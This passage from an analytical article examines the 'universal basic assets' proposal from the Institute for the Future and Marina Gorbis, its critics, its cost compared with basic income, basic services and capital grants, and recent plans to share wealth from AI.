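- jobs and skills that prepare California for new technology, climate change and other shocks

Governing reported that the targets included a million new jobs in clean energy and a federal and state jobs guarantee by 2030. The Los Angeles Times' *A 'new social compact'* (2021) emphasised the call for higher wages and the commission's grim account of poverty in a rich state.

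Wealth had headed the list in September 2019, but none of the five final goals is about owning anything, unless a good job counts as an asset, as it does for Gorbis. IFTF could frame the commission's discussions, but Newsom had set its mandate, which probably explains much of this. According to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Future of Work Commission*, the social compact was to take "work and jobs as the starting point", whereas UBA starts from the worry that jobs will no longer provide security.

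The commission could only make recommendations, and Governing noted at the time that it was unclear how they would become policy. It also noted that the report had little on gig work. That is surprising because IFTF's interest in the subject began with Uber and Upwork, but California's voters had just settled part of the question in November 2020 by approving a measure that let app companies treat drivers as contractors.

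The state has not introduced a jobs guarantee. It has raised some wages, notably to $20 an hour for workers at large fast-food chains from April 2024. That increase came from a separate law after a long union campaign, so it is poor evidence of the commission's influence. The commission gave the Institute for the Future direct contact with a government, but there is no clear case of a recommendation becoming law because of the commission.

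### Equitable Enterprise

IFTF next concentrated on business ownership through its Equitable Enterprise Initiative, a two-year programme with funding from the Ford, Hilton, Irvine, Kellogg and Robert Wood Johnson foundations. IFTF defines an equitable enterprise as one that shares its benefits with the people who contribute to it and the communities around it, as well as with investors.

The main research consisted of 25 interviews with 29 people who founded, ran or supported such businesses. IFTF's *A Research Process for Investigating the Future of Business and Work* reports that there is no typical example, although the researchers had expected to describe one. The Arizmendi cooperatives in the San Francisco Bay Area are mostly bakeries. They have existed for decades, and each has 20 to 50 worker-owners who can run it together. The Drivers Cooperative in New York competes with Uber and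 Lyft through an app, which needs many drivers before it is much use to passengers. The cooperative hopes to take on as many drivers as possible and change the whole industry.

The Institute for the Future's *Enterprise Reimagined*, which contains the full findings, describes a conflict that the UBA essays omit. Leaders of these businesses had to balance the organisation's mission against maximising their staff's wages and wealth. They also disagreed about strategy, since some wanted to use the existing system to spread ownership more widely and others wanted to replace it. Interviews are a good way to learn about such conflicts, but they are weak evidence on whether workers end up better off. People who run or promote cooperatives have reason to believe in them, and the project had no matched group of ordinary companies for comparison.

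The programme also produced a map of six "levers", or areas where new institutions could help. In *Re-Working the Future*, an article from about 2024, Gorbis illustrates the map with existing organisations. Guilded is a cooperative that gives freelancers purchasing power and access to benefits. The Kensington Corridor Trust in Philadelphia buys neighbourhood property with philanthropic and government support to keep it affordable and under local control. The trust is a more concrete model for property than anything in the original framework.

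Gorbis writes in the article that United Airlines paid 20.9 per cent of its 2019 revenue to employees and 38.7 per cent to shareholders. The shareholder figure is wrong, because 38.7 per cent of United's revenue of about $43 billion would be nearly $17 billion, more than five times its profit that year of about $3 billion.

The last newsletter on the programme's page, the Institute for the Future's *Equitable Enterprise Initiative Conversations*, covers the institute's Ten-Year Forecast for 2023. Gorbis has since continued with the subject in *Uncanny Valley of Economics & Work*, a session of the institute's forecast for 2025 to 2035, where she looks at how AI may change work, wealth and assets.

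Her most recent statement is the essay *We need not focus so much on AI technology* (Gorbis, 2026), written in January 2026. She recalls that she and many others once expected the internet to spread power and knowledge, and concludes that its overall effect has been to centralise and polarise. She expects AI to produce whatever outcomes the economic system rewards, so its effects will depend on who owns, funds and regulates the "AI stack", from chips and computing centres to applications. A few American companies dominate the stack now, and she suggests that a European version might do more to strengthen workers. Her attention had moved to the ownership of the infrastructure behind AI tools since 2017, when she wanted people to own their data and have access to the tools.

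## How others judged the proposal

UBA attracted a good deal of friendly attention but little close examination. Most articles about it repeat Gorbis's definition and her three classes of ownership. The fullest assessment is the 2019 paper by Demos Helsinki, which compares UBA, UBI and UBS as responses to the growing scarcity of secure, well-paid jobs.

### UBA beside basic income and basic services

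Demos Helsinki compared the three ideas on six points:

| | UBI | UBS | UBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main asset | Money | Money and public services | Many kinds of asset |
| What society needs first | Jobs and public spending | Jobs and public spending | Flexible forms of ownership |
| What makes it universal | Everyone has a right to the same benefit | Everyone uses the same public services | Everyone uses public and open assets |
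| Preferred ownership | Private | Public | Private, public and open |
| Source of fairness | An unconditional minimum income | Equal access to necessities | Equal access to necessities, and access through commons |
| Assumed behaviour | Rational | Dependent on context | Collaborative, changing and dependent on context |

Demos Helsinki sees two strengths in UBA. The proposal is based on the idea that many things contribute to people's wellbeing and that their importance changes over time. It is also an attempt to find solutions beyond a welfare state that depends on taxes. Most plans for UBI, and UBS too, assume that most people will go on earning. If paid work became much rarer, tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help. Demos Helsinki suggests that shared assets could then make up part of the loss.

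The first strength is real, because cash does not buy everything. On a platform such as Airbnb or Uber, one bad review can stop someone from getting a room or a ride, however much they are willing to pay.

The second is doubtful. The table doesn't list public spending as a condition for UBA, but IFTF's public assets include schools, health care and utilities, which governments fund largely through taxes. A collapse in tax revenue would damage those assets as badly as it would damage UBS. The open assets would be least affected, but they are mostly digital and cannot house or feed anyone.

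Demos Helsinki sees the greatest promise of UBA in the control it could give people over assets. Google and Facebook give people free access to valuable tools, but users have little say in how the companies run them. People who felt they shared ownership of such tools might use them better and help maintain them. This is a reasonable guess, but Demos Helsinki had no trial of UBA to test it against. It also used IFTF's figures on social mobility unchanged.

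It concludes that UBA is "more a metaphor, or a direction of discovery" than a single policy. It still takes the idea seriously, arguing that people will need wider access to assets as well as a minimum cash income and public services. Finland could run a trial of something close to UBI because the government knew whom to pay and how much, but UBA as described here is not specific enough to test in this way.

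### Open assets and the commons

Michel Bauwens, who founded the P2P Foundation to study and promote production by communities of equals, objects to the proposal's category of open assets. On the foundation's wiki, he argues that IFTF confuses commons with open-access resources and leaves out material commons.

Anyone may use an open-access resource without limit, but a community governs a commons, partly by keeping some people out. Villagers who share a pasture, for example, have to limit how many animals graze there, and whose, or the grass runs out.

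IFTF defines open assets differently from text to text. In Resilience, a defined group governs them. The definitions in Quartz and in its manifesto omit this group and describe open assets as "communally created and open to everyone". Under that wording, open-source software that its makers abandoned years ago still counts, although no community looks after it. Both wordings exclude the pasture, so Bauwens is right about resources with restricted access.

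Bauwens is less right that IFTF leaves out everything material. Gorbis's essay gives two physical examples, Burning Man and Freespace, a network of temporary community spaces. But Burning Man turns away people without tickets, so it fails her test of openness and is closer to the kind of commons he has in mind.

Other readers had trouble with the category of open assets too. Futurism described these assets as belonging to a defined group, then gave as an example the air, which no group owns. The Daily Alternative's *After UBI, another tool for liberation... Universal Basic Assets*, a sympathetic blog post from January 2018, asked how open assets differed from the commons that the British writer George Monbiot describes. Demos Helsinki avoided the difficulty by calling them "common" assets in its own diagram.

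The confusion matters for policy because it affects cooperatives, which Gorbis recommends. A housing cooperative belongs to its members jointly, not to one person or to the state, and it has to refuse newcomers when its flats are full. It therefore doesn't fit clearly into any of her three classes. IFTF could solve this by defining the third class as assets that a community governs, whether or not everyone may use them.

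### What it would cost

Futurism, which had found IFTF vague about putting UBA into practice, also asked how anyone could share open assets equally. A government can count money and measure land, but it can't do the same with open-source software, which also crosses borders. This objection is weaker than it looks, because software, unlike homestead land, does not need to be divided. People may instead lack a computer, a connection or the skill to use the software.

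Measurement is a much bigger problem for ordinary assets. A universal claim to housing means little until somebody decides how large the home should be, where it should be, and what the rent should be. Without such standards nobody can estimate what the listed assets would cost, and neither Gorbis's 2017 essays nor the manifesto's introduction gives a total.

Prices do exist for the rival ideas. The British figures that Demos Helsinki cites, £42 billion a year for UBS and £250 billion for UBI, come from Portes, Reed and Percy (2017), in *Social prosperity for the future*. Their £42 billion would buy four things:

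- 1.5 million new social homes, free of rent, for people in need (£13 billion a year once all are built)
- 1.8 billion meals a year for households that struggle to afford food (£4 billion)
- free local bus travel (£5.2 billion)
- a basic mobile phone service, home internet and a television licence for everyone (£19.9 billion)

The £250 billion would pay every citizen, including children, £73.10 a week, which was then the rate of unemployment benefit. This total is the payment multiplied by the population, without subtracting spending on benefits that a UBI might replace.

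Portes and colleagues calculate that the money for UBS, if the government handed it out as cash, would give each person £12.47 a week. A UBI of £73.10 a week costs about six times as much as UBS mainly because it gives people about six times as much, so the comparison does not show that services are six times more efficient than cash. The homes and meals in UBS go only to people who need them, and are universal only in the sense that anyone might one day qualify. This is largely why the services reach the poorest better than cash does, with an average benefit of £83 a week for the bottom tenth.

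Neither figure is an estimate for UBA. The £42 billion leaves out health care and schools because Britain already provides them free. IFTF's list includes both, so providing everything on it in the United States would cost far more.

One asset policy that Gorbis cites as a precedent does have a cost estimate. *Your Stake in America*, a 1999 article by Ackerman and Alstott, estimates that giving young Americans $80,000 each would cost about $255 billion a year, enough for some 3.2 million grants. That was slightly less than the country then spent on defence and about 2.6 per cent of American output, a little more than the share of British output that UBS would take.

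About 4 million American citizens now turn 21 each year, so the same grant would cost roughly $320 billion a year if all of them qualified. But prices have almost doubled since 1999, so a grant with the original buying power would be about $155,000 and would cost about $620 billion a year, or 2 per cent of output.

Ackerman and Alstott first proposed to raise the money with a yearly tax of 2 per cent on any wealth above $80,000. *Why Stakeholding?* (Ackerman and Alstott, 2004) set the threshold at $230,000 instead, so that four-fifths of Americans would pay nothing. People who had done well would also repay the grant with interest when they died, which would eventually allow the government to reduce or even abolish the wealth tax. The plan would still redistribute wealth on a very large scale.

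### If people spend or sell their stake

The usual worry about capital grants is that some people will waste them. Ackerman and Alstott call this "stakeblowing" and designed their grant to reduce it. Only people who finish high school and stay out of crime would control the money, which they would get in four yearly payments of $20,000 from the age of 21. The 1999 version, however, let students draw on it earlier for college. People who drop out of high school would receive only the interest.

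Within those limits, people could spend the money on anything, including a trip to Las Vegas. Ackerman and Alstott reject a list of approved purposes because they think people in their twenties are adults, and that millions of others should not lose a fair start because of the mistakes of a few. They criticize UBI in turn, comparing it to a trust that protects a spendthrift nephew from himself. They calculate that $80,000 could buy an income of about $400 a month for life. A young man who needs $20,000 to train as a car mechanic could pay for the course at once with a grant, but he would have to save a $400 monthly income for more than four years. Anyone who prefers the monthly income can use the grant to buy it.

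This is a good defence of the grant as a fair start in life, but a poorer one of the grant as a form of UBA, which aims to give people lasting access to basic assets. Somebody who has lost the whole sum by 25 has no stake at 50. Futurism similarly argued that if poor money management is a problem for UBI, it is a problem for assets too.

People may also sell a stake cheaply because they need cash now. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them quickly for very little. A government can prevent this by restricting sales. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, give a reason for restrictions besides protecting the seller. If ownership becomes concentrated, a few rich people may gain undue political influence, which harms everyone else. But a restriction also makes a stake less useful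 to its owner. The mechanic could not pay for the course with shares he may not sell until he is 40.

UBA's critics overlook that the danger of people selling their share applies only to private assets, one of the three classes. Nobody can sell their share of a public library, a park or Wikipedia.

### Who took up the idea

The phrase "universal basic assets" came into wider use than IFTF's framework. In April 2018 Fast Company used it as a general name for plans to give people a share of collective wealth, including one from IPPR, a British think tank. IPPR's *Owning the Future* proposed a Citizens' Wealth Fund that would hold public assets and corporate shares on behalf of the public. Its money would come from selling some public assets, wealth taxes, and a tax that companies pay in shares. The fund could pay every citizen a dividend and help finance universal basic services. IPPR had proposed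 a specific institution with a source of income, whereas IFTF had proposed a way of classifying assets. IFTF nevertheless included the Fast Company article in its press list for UBA.

Douglas Rushkoff, an American writer on technology, used UBA to argue against UBI. In *How Silicon Valley Came to Support Universal Basic Income*, Rushkoff (2018) recalls a visit to Uber's headquarters in 2016, where an employee responded to his criticism of the company by asking about UBI. He had been an ardent supporter of UBI, but came to believe that technology companies liked it because they could go on exploiting workers and customers while the government gave those people enough cash to keep buying, and the money would return to the companies. He wants people to have ownership instead. For example, a company like Uber could give 10 per cent of itself to its workers and another 10 per cent to the towns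 that provide its roads.

Rushkoff credits Gorbis with first proposing UBA, so she clearly influenced him, but he was not an independent judge. Her essay in Resilience opens with a quotation from him and describes him as an IFTF fellow. He also repeats her mistaken claim about Denmark in a stronger form.

Rushkoff's argument also has a gap. If people spend a UBI at Amazon, they will probably spend dividends from an ownership stake there too, although the stake would also give them a vote and a share of the profits that Amazon makes from them. A worker with a secure income can more easily refuse a bad job, which would weaken Uber's power over its drivers. Rushkoff says that UBI makes people more willing to take risks, but he does not explain why they would not take the risk of starting the cooperatives he favours.

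Capita's *Foundations for a post-Covid social contract* (2020) is the clearest case of an organisation adopting IFTF's framework. Capita, an American group concerned with young children and their families, quotes Gorbis, uses IFTF's three classes of assets, and argues that the country needs "an ownership strategy" as well as an income strategy. It also argues that UBI costs too much, and wrongly claims that the presidential candidate Andrew Yang's plan would exceed the whole federal budget. Yang's $1,000 a month for every adult citizen would have cost about $2.8 trillion a year before any savings, while the government spent about $4.4 trillion in 2019.

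Capita's main example, rural electrification, is better. Private companies had found it too expensive to run power lines to scattered farms, so from 1936 the federal government lent money for the work, much of it to cooperatives owned by their customers. Many of these cooperatives still exist. They show that public money can create assets that neither the state nor outside investors own. Capita calls them public assets, but IFTF reserves that class for things that government bodies manage, and the cooperatives are governed by their members. The cooperatives are the kind of material commons that Bauwens found missing.

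### Plans to share the wealth from AI

Recent plans to share the gains from AI respond to Gorbis's fear that machines will shift income from workers to owners. They deal mostly with shares, and much less with the skills, communities and open resources that IFTF counts as assets.

Universal basic capital is the closest idea to her private assets. In *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, Nathan Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, argues for spreading ownership before the profits arrive instead of taxing the rich afterwards. He describes one plan in which large listed companies would hand over new shares worth 2 per cent of their value every year. Every adult who votes would get an account, so the plan is not quite universal. The accounts would be invested across the stock market, and holders would have to leave them alone for at least 20 years. If the companies contributed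 for 20 years and nobody sold, the accounts would hold about a third of the companies' shares.

The United States has made a small start with investment accounts for children. The federal government deposits $1,000 in an account for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028, families can add up to $5,000 a year, and the money stays invested until the child is 18. Gardels puts the cost at roughly $30 billion a year, but the deposits come to less than $4 billion a year, based on about 3.6 million annual births.

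The accounts could widen the gap between rich and poor children. At a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. A child whose parents add the full $5,000 every year would have more than $140,000. Baby bonds avoid this by giving larger deposits to poorer families.

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Gardels reports in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the first money would come from. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately suggested a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent on the market value of large companies, payable in shares.

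OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and reports more than 400 responses. OpenAI followed up in August with grants to 14 independent projects, announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

Altman has also moved from UBI towards collective ownership, perhaps of computing power instead of shares. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks objects that nobody can pay rent with computing power, and that the companies that would owe the most tax should not design the alternative to that tax. Weeks prefers something like Norway's oil fund, which is worth about $2 trillion. The Norwegian parliament sets its rules, and the returns help pay for public services. The objection about design is fair, but a public fund is compatible with higher taxes, and Weeks notes that OpenAI's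 own paper calls for both.

Gardels does not mention UBA in either article, nor does OpenAI in its announcements, so it would be a mistake to credit IFTF with these plans. The basic idea is also much older. Ackerman and Alstott trace their grant to the eighteenth-century writer Thomas Paine, and Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982.

Trammell and Ho compare the new plans by how much control they give citizens over capital. UBI gives the least, since people only receive money and vote for the politicians who tax the companies. A public fund gives more because the state can also vote as a shareholder. Under universal basic capital, citizens can own the shares themselves. UBA has no single place on this scale because IFTF would accept any of the three.

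The case for more control is that a UBI may not last. If companies no longer need workers, ordinary people lose the power to strike, and the owners of the machines may no longer agree to support them. Trammell and Ho think this may be too gloomy, since every rich country already pays large sums to people who do not work, especially the elderly. But most of the elderly earned their pensions by working, and they live in economies that still depend on workers, so their security is weak evidence about a society that needs very few workers.
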